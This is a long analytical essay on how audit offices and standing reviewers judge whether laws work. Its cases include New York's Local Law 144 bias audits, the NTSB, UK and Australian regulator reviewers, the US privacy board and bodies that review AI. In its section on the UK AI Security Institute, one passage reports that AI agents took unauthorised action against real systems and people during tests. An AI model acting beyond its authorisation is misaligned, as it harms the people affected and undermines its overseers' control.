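In December 2023 the GAO reported on whether federal agencies were meeting the requirements for their own use of AI. The UK's National Audit Office (NAO) audits central government for Parliament, and its March 2024 report on AI was also about government use. The European Court of Auditors examines the EU's spending and policies. Despite its name, it doesn't hear lawsuits. Its 2024 audit of the EU's AI plans called for stronger governance and more focused investment, and a member of the court argued two years later that reality checks were still necessary, according to ECA Journal's *From experimentation to integration* (2026).

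None of these audits assessed whether a rule for AI developers reduces risk. The NAO came closer in 2023, when it examined whether Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, was ready to enforce new online safety rules. But Parliament hadn't yet passed the law, so the auditors could assess only the preparations. The NAO is also legally barred from questioning the merits of a policy's objectives, though it may report that the policy is missing them.

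Audit offices can assess effectiveness when the evidence exists. In 1987 the GAO reviewed research on laws that raised the drinking age and concluded that the laws reduced crashes among the young people affected. States had raised the age at different times, so researchers could compare them. They have no similar comparison for California's SB 53.

### How New York's hiring law is supposed to work

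New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of hiring software, has attracted more outside scrutiny than most AI rules. Researchers have twice studied how employers responded to it, and the state comptroller has audited the city department that enforces it.

The main figure in a bias audit is the impact ratio. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 50% for men and 40% for women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the "four-fifths rule". Local Law 144 doesn't require anyone to meet that threshold.

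Legislators hoped applicants would read the audit results and avoid employers with biased software, leading employers to choose fairer tools. But employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The city's rules cover software only if an employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same program and only one would need an audit.

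### Searching for the audits

Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), the first large study, covers the law's early months. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked the students' findings. The employers were mainly companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the study covers professional jobs better than jobs in shops or warehouses.

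Only 18 of the 391 employers had posted an audit, and 13 had posted the required notice to applicants. Among the 267 with jobs open in New York City, the figures were 14 and 12. (Employers may send the notice by email or post, which the students couldn't see because they didn't apply for the jobs.)

These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no published audit might not use such software, might have decided that its software fell outside the rules, or might be ignoring them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders can't tell which explanation is true. When they wrote to the employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them.

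The published results were also suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios fell below 0.8, yet people in the auditing industry had told the researchers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that threshold. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. This may be rational, because the maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to about $550,000 a year, and a discrimination suit based on a bad audit could cost much more.

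Consumer Reports' *New Research*, an account by one of the organisations behind the study, concludes that laws like this create a lot of work for consumers, who probably won't do it. Even the students, who were trained to look for audits, found the search frustrating.

### Reading the audits

A second team, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit it could find from July 2023 to early November 2024 for *Auditing the Audits* (2025). It obtained 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering a particular tool and job. The reports came from only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Two of the researchers worked for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination, but the team published its data and code so that others could check the results.

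In this larger collection, 53% of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier count of nine in 386, because each audit reports many ratios and only one has to be below 0.8 for the audit to count toward the 53%.

The bigger problem was what the audits left out. In 83% of them, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. The group's true selection rate must then lie between these limits:

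selected ÷ (applied + unknown) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + unknown) ÷ (applied + unknown)

In the example above, suppose another 50 applicants hadn't stated their sex. If all 50 were women and the software rejected them all, it advanced 40 of 150 women, and their impact ratio was 0.53 rather than 0.8. If it advanced them all, the ratio was 1.2. The same audit is therefore consistent with either serious bias against women or an advantage for them.

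Where audits disclosed the number of unknown applicants, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 on this assumption. The researchers acknowledge that the unknown applicants probably don't all come from one group. When they spread them across groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, the share fell to 28%. Both percentages show what is possible and do not estimate how many tools are biased.

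Some audits contained little information about the employer that posted them. The law lets auditors pool data from several companies that use the same tool, so an employer can publish results that include few or none of its own applicants. Auditors may also use test data when they have too little real data. About 16% of the reports used test data, and in at least one case the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. A city official could confirm that such an audit existed without learning anything about how the employer treats applicants.

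### What the comptroller tested

In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published his office's audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced Local Law 144. The audit covered July 2023, when enforcement began, to June 2025. The auditors examined whether the department had designed and operated an effective enforcement system, and concluded that enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). This finding concerns the department's performance, not the law's effect on applicants.

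Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, describe the method. Auditors interviewed officials from three city agencies, read the department's procedures, and phoned the city's 311 helpline with test complaints. They also went back over the department's own review of 32 companies. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, a consultancy that sells bias audits and could gain from stricter enforcement.)

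The department relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the auditors' test calls never reached it. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026), a local news article written with the help of AI, says that the department received only two complaints about hiring software during the period.

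In June 2025 the department's commissioner, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the City Council that it hadn't received a significant number of complaints. After the test calls, the low number was no longer very reassuring. Even with a perfect helpline, complaints would probably be rare, because applicants seldom know whether software rejected them or whether the law covers it.

In their other main test, the auditors repeated the department's review of 32 companies that had published bias audits. They found at least 17 potential problems where officials had found one, in areas such as the quality of the bias audit, the independence of its auditor and whether the company had posted the results properly.

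Because both reviews covered the same companies, the difference in their findings is strong evidence that the department's checks were poor. Nobody has determined that all 17 potential violations were real, but even if only six were, the department would have missed at least five.

The comparison is much weaker evidence about employers in general. The 32 companies came from publications by Cornell and the ACLU, and all of them had at least published something. The sample didn't include employers that ignored the law entirely, so nobody can use the 17 problems to estimate how common violations are in New York.

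The auditors also looked for causes. They found that the department hadn't used its formal enforcement workbook in these reviews or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help. Mayuga (2025) gave the Council a more basic explanation in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*: her department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, and the previous administration had given it no new resources to enforce the law. Both explanations could be right, but the department could cheaply fix only the problems the auditors found.

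The auditors made 13 recommendations, and the department fully accepted ten and partly accepted one. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training, and closer reviews of bias audits with help from the technology office. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. It also wouldn't commit to investigating all the potential violations the auditors had identified.

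The department said in its defense that it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The point about resources is reasonable, since a city with many urgent problems may not want to spend its money on regulating hiring software. But the lack of evidence is a weak defense, because the department had mostly waited for complaints that couldn't get through and was now refusing to look elsewhere.

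### Whether hiring became fairer

None of this establishes whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination. The comptroller's auditors tested how the city handled complaints and checked documents. They didn't examine whom employers hired, and because their powers cover public agencies, they couldn't easily have obtained private companies' hiring records. The two academic teams worked from published material, and Wright and colleagues concluded that researchers couldn't tell whether the law was reducing discrimination, increasing it or making it harder to monitor.

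The law could be doing some good despite poor compliance. An employer might commission an audit, see a low impact ratio, and switch to a fairer tool without publishing anything. Researchers would count that employer among those with no audit, even though the law had worked as its supporters hoped.

It could also do harm or have no effect. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs to comply. If people now make those decisions, applicants benefit only if those people are less biased than the software, and the law doesn't require an audit of human recruiters. Other employers may avoid testing their software because the results could help someone sue them. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* warns that a change in state law has highlighted the risk of continuing to use a tool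 after an audit shows unequal results. That risk gives employers a reason to fix biased tools, but perhaps also another reason not to test them.

Better enforcement alone wouldn't settle the question, because employers could publish more ratios without discriminating less. Researchers could compare employers inside and outside the city by sending them matched fictional applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent race or sex, a standard way of measuring discrimination. It's too late to do this for the period before July 2023, so they would have to rely on older studies or employers' records to see whether the gap had changed.

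An auditor could still help by asking whether the department collects the information that such a study would need. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit their audits to the enforcing agency, which would publish them all in one place and keep the old ones. Some employers replace last year's audit with the new one at the same web address. The team found 25 reports for 2023 but could find 2024 successors for only 13 of them. A complete archive would show whether impact ratios were changing and which employers had stopped reporting, though not what happened to applicants.

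### What happened after the audit

Mayor Zohran Mamdani took office in January 2026 and appointed Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, to run the department. It now has more money, more staff and a research division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools to prepare for tougher enforcement.

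So far there is little sign that the department is enforcing Local Law 144 with the same energy. Gibson Dunn's April review, *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026), describes cases about delivery workers' pay and illegal fees at employment agencies, but none under the hiring law. The research division's leader told Law360 that the division has helped recover $131.5 million from DoorDash for delivery workers and will focus on wage enforcement (*NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division*). In October the department proposed a new AI rule, but it concerns customer-service chatbots (Sundaram, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, 2026).

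If enforcement of the hiring law improves, it will be hard to say how much credit the comptroller deserves, because Levine arrived a month after the audit with a mandate to be tougher on companies generally. He might have fixed the complaints system anyway, or he might never have noticed its problems without the auditors.

City legislators have taken up some of the auditors' concerns. In May 2026 Council Member Julie Won introduced a bill to create an AI oversight office inside the department to receive complaints and recommend enforcement. The bill was still in committee in June. The Council has also ordered a study of how automated tools affect employees, including in hiring, but New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) limits it to city employees. The study therefore excludes applicants to private employers, whom Local Law 144 was mainly meant to protect.

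Connecticut has passed a law on hiring software that draws on New York's but requires notices instead of bias audits. It takes effect in October 2027, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Nobody has measured what New York's audits achieve, so Connecticut's legislators couldn't know whether the audits they left out were useful or an expensive formality.

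### Coming back three years later

The comptroller hasn't yet published a follow-up on Local Law 144, but his office has done one on the city government's own use of AI. In 2023 the office examined a sample of agencies, including the police and the schools, and concluded that "NYC does not have an effective AI governance framework" (City & State (2023)). Each agency had developed its own approach to tools that could be biased or inaccurate.

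The auditors checked again in 2026 and found that by April the city had only partly carried out their recommendations. It had defined AI, issued preliminary guidance on generative AI, set up a steering committee and begun assessing risks. But City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city still had no complete list of its AI tools, no consistent standards and no formal way for the public to raise concerns. Some risk assessments were voluntary, and agencies decided what to report about their own tools. The city replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of AI tools.

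A follow-up like this makes it harder for an agency to accept a recommendation without acting on it. But generative tools spread widely in the three years between the two audits. An audit office responsible for a whole government can't return to every subject each year, as a reviewer devoted to a single law could.

In late 2025 the City Council passed laws that address several of the remaining gaps. They require an independent office to audit city agencies' AI tools and investigate complaints from the public, according to the New York City Council's *City Council Establishes New AI Oversight Office* (2025). The city was supposed to create the office by June 2026. By August it had set aside money for six positions but had announced nothing further about the office's work.

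## Standing reviewers outside AI and their record

Standing review bodies concentrate on one law or one group of regulators, unlike general audit offices. Governments have used them for decades in fields such as terrorism, health care and transport. Five examples show how much their designs vary.

| Reviewer | Who appoints it | Access to information | Duty to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation (UK) | Home Secretary and Treasury | Secret files, mostly by custom | None in law, though ministers usually reply |
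| Professional Standards Authority (UK) | Mainly the Privy Council | Regulators must cooperate | None |
| Financial Regulator Assessment Authority (Australia) | A Treasury minister; the head of the Treasury also has a seat | Regulators must cooperate | None, but the minister must put its regular reports before Parliament |
| Office for Environmental Protection (England and Northern Ireland) | Mainly the Environment Secretary | Public authorities must cooperate and answer formal notices | Ministers must answer its yearly progress report within 12 months |
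| National Transportation Safety Board (US) | President, with the Senate's approval | Wreckage, records and sworn testimony | Transportation Secretary must answer within 90 days |

### One lawyer with a security clearance

Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation is a single expert, in recent decades a senior barrister, who studies how the country's terrorism laws work in practice. The post dates from the late 1970s and has a renewable three-year term, according to the European Court of Human Rights in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*. The reviewer must report every year on the main terrorism statute and can choose which others to examine. The University of Birmingham's *The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation* (2018) notes that no single act sets out the reviewer's appointment, duties and powers.

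David Anderson was the UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation from 2011 to 2017. Anderson (2014), in *Independent Review of Terrorism Laws*, described the model as combining independence from government, unrestricted access to secret documents and staff, and prompt publication of reports, whatever they conclude. He knew of only two governments that invited review on those terms.

The reviewer's access depends mostly on custom. Jonathan Hall, who took over in 2019, argues in Counsel's *To review or monitor terror laws* that this may be an advantage, because if a law listed what officials had to provide, they could refuse to provide anything else. He points out that Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee has statutory powers but still complains of poor cooperation. He may be right, but goodwill is easier to withdraw than a legal right, and a reviewer can't ask for a document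 without knowing it exists.

Anderson's 2015 report on surveillance, *A Question of Trust*, is the best-known result. It made 124 recommendations, including a single new law to replace many old ones and a much larger role for judges in approving warrants. The Investigatory Powers Act, which Parliament passed the next year, replaced much of the old law and required a judge to approve most warrants, but only after a minister had signed them, which was less than Anderson wanted. The report also doesn't deserve all the credit for the Act, because Edward Snowden's leaks had already forced a public debate and two other reviews also called for a new law.

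In 2016 ministers asked Anderson to assess whether the intelligence agencies needed their powers to collect data in bulk. He and a small team of security-cleared specialists studied about 60 cases and asked whether a less intrusive method could have achieved the same result. They found the case proven for three of the four powers, and promising but unproven for the fourth, large-scale hacking.

This is a sensible way to assess a measure against rare events, because it reconstructs what would have happened in each case and doesn't require a large number of attacks. But the agencies supplied the cases and had a strong incentive to choose their successes.

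### Scoring regulators against a list

The Professional Standards Authority oversees ten regulators that register and discipline British health and care workers, such as nurses and pharmacists. Parliament created its predecessor in 2002, after an inquiry into the deaths of babies who had heart surgery in Bristol. Each year the authority checks the regulators against 18 published standards and reports how many each one met. In some years it also audits a sample of disciplinary cases.

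Published standards make it easy to see whether a regulator is improving. The nursing regulator met 11 standards in the review of June 2025 and 9 in the next one, according to the Professional Standards Authority's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26*. The pharmacy regulator in Northern Ireland rose from 11 to 14, and every other regulator met at least 16.

A regulator can meet most of its standards and still fail seriously on one. The Health and Care Professions Council, which regulates paramedics and physiotherapists among others, met 16 standards in 2025/26. But for the eleventh year in a row it failed the one on how quickly it handles cases, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from the PSA* (2026), a summary of the Professional Standards Authority's letter to MPs. The authority found avoidable or unexplained delays in 40% of the cases it audited. It had accurately reported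 the problem every year, but the council still hadn't fixed it.

The authority can also miss problems that its standards don't reveal. Its earlier reviews of the nursing regulator had mainly criticised slow casework. Then a whistleblower went to the press, and in July 2024 an outside review described racism and bullying inside the organisation. The authority gave the regulator its score of 11 after that. A year later it found no evidence of "substantial and sustained improvement", according to Healthcare Management's *No evidence of substantial and sustained improvement found at NMC*.

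These scores measure how well a regulator is run. Even if a regulator met all 18 standards, nobody could infer from that how many patients it had protected. Comparisons over time will also soon become harder, because the Professional Standards Authority introduced new standards in 2026 and won't publish the first review that uses them until September 2027.

### Reviewing a regulator less often

A royal commission led by Kenneth Hayne exposed widespread misconduct in Australian banking. It also found that nobody was regularly and independently checking the two main financial regulators. ASIC polices how financial companies treat customers, and APRA supervises whether banks and insurers are sound. The *Financial Regulator Assessment Authority Act 2021* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2021) then created an authority to assess the "effectiveness and capability" of both.

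Australia's Financial Regulatory Assessment Authority has an independent chair, two other part-time members and the head of the Treasury, according to the trade publication REB. Kavanagh explains in *Financial Regulatory Assessment Authority bill passed* that it can't comment on individual enforcement cases or order the regulators to accept its recommendations. Legislators set these limits to protect the regulators' independence.

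Its first report, in August 2022, examined ASIC's strategy, licensing and surveillance, and found it generally effective and capable in those areas but weak in its use of data and technology. The report did not examine enforcement, which Hayne had criticised most sharply, especially ASIC's reluctance to take banks to court. In 2024 a Senate committee that investigated enforcement concluded that ASIC had comprehensively failed. The two reports don't strictly contradict each other, but a minister who read only the first would have had a much more favourable view of ASIC.

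The authority was meant to report every two years. In May 2023, when the authority was less than two years old, the government announced a change to every five years (Ford, 2023, *Industry questions reduced ASIC oversight*). The government said this would reduce the burden on the regulators, according to ifa's *Maintain biennial reviews of regulators*. The Governance Institute, a professional body, wanted to keep the original schedule. The Act now provides for assessments every five years.

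The government's argument has some merit, because a regulator that spends months preparing for a review and a year acting on it will have few results to report when the next one begins. But Australian parliaments last at most three years, so a government can now serve a full term without receiving a regular report. Between those reports, the authority can examine a problem only if the minister asks it to.

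### A watchdog that can sue

When Britain was in the EU, the European Commission could take it to court for breaking environmental law. Parliament created the Office for Environmental Protection in 2021 to replace part of that oversight. The office reports each year on whether the government is on course to meet its environmental targets, and ministers have to answer its recommendations publicly.

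The office can also investigate a public authority it suspects of seriously breaking environmental law. If it isn't satisfied with the authority's answers, it can ask the High Court for an "environmental review", which resembles judicial review. The office doesn't need a personal stake in the matter, so it avoids one of the main obstacles that stop campaigners from challenging a weak regulator.

The office investigated sewage spills and concluded in December 2024 that the environment department, the Environment Agency and the water regulator Ofwat had each failed to comply with the law on when companies may release untreated sewage. All three had misunderstood their duties, and they began to change their approach during the investigation. The threat of court may have contributed to the change, although public anger about sewage was intense by then.

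The office can also intervene in other people's cases. In July 2025 the Court of Appeal gave its first ruling on ministers' duty to consider a set of environmental principles when they make policy. The office had intervened in that case, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *Court of Appeal hands down decision in R (Rights* (2025). The judges confirmed that ministers who skip the required assessment can't make up for it later, according to the Office for Environmental Protection's *OEP notes Court of Appeal decision on application of the EPPS*. This makes the duty harder to evade, but a minister can still do the assessment on time and choose a policy that harms the environment. A reviewer with the power to sue can get into court more easily than a campaigner, but the judge will still decide whether the minister acted lawfully.

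### Separating the investigator from the regulator

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and major accidents on railways, roads, ships and pipelines. Congress set it up in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation and made it a separate body in 1974. The department writes safety rules and runs parts of the transport system, so it may be partly at fault for an accident. Congress decided that an investigator had to be "totally separate and independent" from any other agency to investigate properly, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*.

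In 2024, for example, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 over Oregon. The NTSB found that Boeing had delivered the plane without four critical bolts. It mainly blamed Boeing's poor training and supervision of factory workers, but it also blamed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whose inspections had failed to make Boeing fix a repeated problem with its records. If the FAA had led the investigation, its officials would have had to find fault with their own agency.

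The board can move quickly. In January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Within six weeks the NTSB warned that a helicopter route passed too close to planes using one of the runways, and the Transportation Secretary acted immediately. The board's final report a year later made 50 recommendations. Six months after that, its chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the country was "no closer" to addressing many of the safety gaps, according to WTOP's *NTSB chair pleads for urgency from Congress* (2026). Banning one helicopter route is much easier than carrying out reforms that require money, new equipment and cooperation among several agencies.

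### What an acceptance rate measures

The NTSB keeps the most thorough record of what happens to its advice. It follows each recommendation until it "closes" it, usually after several years, and then classifies the response as acceptable or unacceptable. Recipients have carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 closed recommendations. The rate stayed between 80.5% and 82.5% from 1988 to 2008, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009), but the yearly figures are probably cumulative, so a bad year would barely affect them.

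This figure leaves out every recommendation that is still open, including those that a regulator has resisted for years. In 2025 the NTSB closed five recommendations to the Federal Railroad Administration, all as acceptable. At the end of the year another 38 were still open with responses the board considered unacceptable. A journalism centre that counted differently found that the railroad regulator had acted on only 5 of 81 recommendations (*Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026)).

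The acceptance rate depends heavily on the denominator. In 2025 the NTSB closed 43 recommendations to the Transportation Department's agencies and the Coast Guard, 36 of them as acceptable, for a rate of 84%. If the 197 that remained open with an unacceptable response also counted as refusals, the rate would be 36 out of 240, or 15%. That would be unfair to the agencies, because the 197 had built up over many years and some will eventually succeed. But the 84% is too generous, because it leaves out all 197.

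Even a perfect count of accepted recommendations wouldn't measure influence. If a reviewer makes nine suggestions about paperwork and one to ban a dangerous product, and the government accepts everything except the ban, the acceptance rate is 90%. Officials may have planned some of those changes anyway, and a reviewer who wants a good record can learn to recommend what the government is about to do. A reviewer with a 30% acceptance rate might have achieved more by asking for harder changes.

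The figure also doesn't reflect delay, because a recommendation counts as a success however long the recipient takes to act. After a train collision in Connecticut in 1969, the NTSB began calling for systems that automatically stop a train when the driver makes a mistake. Congress required them in 2008, after a crash near Los Angeles killed 25 people, and railways finished installing them in 2020. By the board's count, accidents that such systems could have prevented killed more than 300 people in the meantime.

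A recommendation can also be accepted and carried out promptly yet do little good. If a reviewer had proposed the third brake light on American cars, the proposal would have counted as a full success, although the light prevented far fewer crashes than predicted. Homendy acknowledges in the NTSB's annual report that the board's full impact is hard to quantify because it measures success by accidents that don't happen.

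A very low acceptance rate for important recommendations is a warning sign, because a reviewer whose advice nobody follows is unlikely to be reducing harm, at least through its recommendations. A high rate could mean several things.

### Studies that measured outcomes

Roel Beetsma, Xavier Debrun and colleagues (2019) compared governments with and without fiscal councils, independent standing bodies that check a government's budget plans. Governments with a council made more accurate and less optimistic budget forecasts. Researchers can measure this unusually well because they can compare a forecast of next year's deficit with the actual deficit a year later. The comparison doesn't prove that the councils caused the difference, since governments that care about honest budgets are also more likely to create a council.

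Richard Carver and Lisa Handley came closer to measuring harm in *Does Torture Prevention Work?* (2016). With researchers in 16 countries, they scored how much torture took place in each country over 30 years and which protections it had in practice. Unannounced visits to prisons and police stations by independent monitors were associated with less torture, but the effect was smaller than that of basic safeguards during detention, such as letting prisoners see a lawyer promptly. Prosecuting torturers also seemed to matter more than the visits, and bodies that only received complaints had no measurable effect.

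The torture scores depend on the researchers' judgement, and countries that admit monitors may be improving for other reasons. This is still much better evidence than an acceptance rate, because it concerns the harm itself. It also suggests that reviewers who inspect do more good than those who wait for complaints, which fits what happened with New York City's hiring law.

Alina Averchenkova and colleagues (2021) examined the Committee on Climate Change, which advises the UK Parliament on cutting emissions. They searched parliamentary debates for references to the committee and found that politicians from different parties relied on its analysis, often to argue for stronger action. This is good evidence that the committee influenced the debate, but it doesn't show how much the committee reduced emissions.

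### Depending on the people under review

Most of these reviewers depend on the bodies they examine. The Home Office pays the terrorism reviewer, according to IFSEC Global, a security news site. The environment department sets the budget of the Office for Environmental Protection, and Treasury staff work for Australia's assessment authority. The Professional Standards Authority gets most of its income from fees paid by the regulators it scores.

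A reviewer can still criticise the bodies that fund it. The Professional Standards Authority has given its worst scores to the nursing regulator, which helps to fund it. The regulators can't stop paying, because the law requires the fees. A reviewer is in a weaker position if a minister can cut its budget next year.

In 2014 the Australian government announced that it would abolish the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, which oversees privacy and freedom of information. The Senate didn't pass the bill, so the office still existed in law, but the government had already withdrawn much of its funding. The office closed its Canberra premises, and the commissioner, John McMillan, worked from home. In the same year the government introduced a bill to abolish Australia's reviewer of terrorism laws, then dropped the plan when it wanted to pass new terrorism laws.

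### Removing the members

The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews whether the government's counterterrorism programmes respect people's rights. Congress created it on the advice of the 9/11 Commission. It has five seats with six-year terms, and needs at least three members in office to conduct its oversight business. Its members and staff can read classified files.

The board has shown that a reviewer can assess effectiveness as well as legality. In January 2014 it reported on a secret programme that collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Officials had defended the programme with a list of successes, which only someone with access to secret files could check. The board's majority checked them and found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome. The report, Snowden's leaks and a court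 ruling against the programme all contributed to Congress's decision to end the bulk collection in 2015.

The board lost its quorum in early 2017, when members left and nobody replaced them, and didn't regain it until late 2018. Members hurried to finish several classified reports before the departures, according to emails described in The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017). A president can therefore disable this kind of reviewer without dismissing anyone, by leaving seats empty.

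In January 2025 the Trump administration asked the board's three Democrats to resign within two days, and dismissed them when they refused. JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025) describes the firing of two of them, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten. The dismissals left one member, the Republican Beth Williams, and no quorum.

LeBlanc and Felten sued. The law doesn't expressly prevent a president from dismissing members, but in May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled that the board's design implied such a limit. Otherwise, he wrote, members would be "beholden to the very authority" they were supposed to oversee (The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*). He ordered the government to reinstate LeBlanc and Felten. In July the D.C. Circuit (2025), an appeals court, suspended his order while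 it considered the case.

The board still released a staff report in April 2026 on Section 702, a law that lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications without a warrant, which sometimes captures Americans' messages too. Congress was about to decide whether to renew the law. The report said that Section 702 was very valuable and that recent reforms had improved compliance. It also warned that the FBI might miss threats if it searched the data for Americans too rarely, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). Those searches had fallen from more than 57,000 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025.

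In 2023, a majority of the full five-member board recommended requiring court approval for most such searches. Williams and the other Republican disagreed. Three years later, a board with different members reviewed the same law and worried about the opposite danger.

Civil liberties groups discounted the 2026 report as the work of one person. A board spokesperson replied that the staff had followed rules the full board adopted in October 2024 for periods without a quorum. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) praised the report as comprehensive and as a strong case for renewing the law. The staff could well be right, since the searches had fallen steeply and the reforms were new. But outsiders can't read the classified evidence, so they have to trust the reviewer, and the dismissals had removed the board members most likely to object to a conclusion that suited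 the government.

A later Supreme Court ruling makes it harder to protect reviewers like these from dismissal. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Court held 6–3 that Congress may not restrict the president's power to dismiss members of independent executive agencies (Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026)). The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission, which can investigate companies and take them to court. The privacy board only investigates, advises and reports, so its former members can argue that it doesn't exercise the kind of power the Court had in mind.

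The appeals court hadn't decided their case by mid-November, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged it to rule for them. The NTSB's independence may be at risk too. Trump dismissed its vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, although the law allows a president to remove members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Congress separated the board from the Transportation Department in 1974 so that it could criticise the department freely, but this doesn't protect the board's members from the president, who also appoints the Transportation Secretary.

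## Reviewers of AI companies and of AI law

Most outside reviewers in AI examine a model or the company that built it. They ask, for example, whether a model could help someone hack a bank, or whether a developer follows its own safety framework. Very few examine whether a law reduces risk.

It would be reassuring if a reviewer found strong safeguards in every model it tested, but that wouldn't show that a law such as California's SB 53 had caused companies to add them.

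| Body | What it examines | Does it ask whether a law works? |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel (EU) | General-purpose models | No |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Frontier models and their safeguards | No |
| Oversight office (New York) | Large developers and their incident reports | Possibly, in its yearly reports |
| Private auditors (Illinois, from 2028) | Developers' compliance | No |
| Independent verification organisations (California) | Risks from AI systems | No |
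| Department of Technology (California) | Definitions in SB 53 | Only whether they are up to date |
| European Commission | The AI Act | Yes, but it enforces part of the Act itself |
| Central monitoring function (UK, planned in 2023) | The UK's whole approach to AI regulation | That was the plan |

### Public bodies that examine models

The EU's AI Act created a scientific panel to advise the AI Office on general-purpose models. The Commission chooses up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI developers. Their strongest tool is the "qualified alert", which they can send to the AI Office if they have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or is powerful enough to fall under the Act's stricter duties. They have to set out the facts and their reasons. The Office can then demand information from the developer or evaluate the model, but the Act doesn't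 oblige it to do either.

An alert concerns a model rather than the Act's rules. If the experts noticed that several companies had obeyed the Act and still released dangerous models, they could send alerts about those models, and the Commission could consider their views when it next reviewed the Act. But the panel's tasks don't include studying whether the Act's duties are strong enough. The panel also can't demand documents from a developer itself and has to ask the Commission to do so.

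The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, is part of the government's science and technology department. Its researchers test frontier models for dangerous abilities and try to break their safeguards. It isn't a regulator, so it relies on voluntary access from developers and can't stop a release.

The institute does produce evidence that an assessor of AI law could use. In July 2026 it published an account of AI agents that took unauthorised action against real systems and people during its tests. It recorded 19 such events across ten test runs (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). These figures come from a tester, not a developer deciding what to report. To calculate a rate, an assessor would still need to know how many other runs had no such events.

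New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services will have legal powers that the British institute lacks. When Governor Hochul announced the RAISE Act in December 2025, her office said the new office would assess large developers and publish a report every year. Those reports could become a useful record of how developers behave. But the new office also writes rules under the act, so if it used the reports to judge whether the act was working, it would be reviewing its own work. It would also need information about developers from before January 2027, when the act's main duties begin.

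### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Schwab and colleagues looked for similar bodies and duties in twenty jurisdictions that don't host a frontier developer, including the EU. They read laws, official guidance and national strategies and recorded each provision in four areas: assessing severe risks, evaluating models, banning dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. A blank in their records means that they looked and found no provision.

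Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of the four areas, but only 22% of all provisions were legally binding. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required the developer of a general-purpose model to have it evaluated. Governments had often set up bodies to study models, but Schwab and colleagues found that almost none of these bodies had the power to act on what they discovered.

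About four in five of the institutions mapped had mandates older than general-purpose AI. This helps explain why so many duties apply to businesses that use AI, such as banks and online platforms, which those institutions already supervised. For example, a bank regulator can tell a bank to be careful with a chatbot, but it can't inspect how an American company trained the chatbot.

The survey is a working paper, and its figures describe the rules as of 30 July 2026. It shows which duties the rules contain and how much legal force those duties have, but not whether any of them reduced harm. Bodies without access to developers would struggle to determine that.

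### Britain's plan to monitor its own rules

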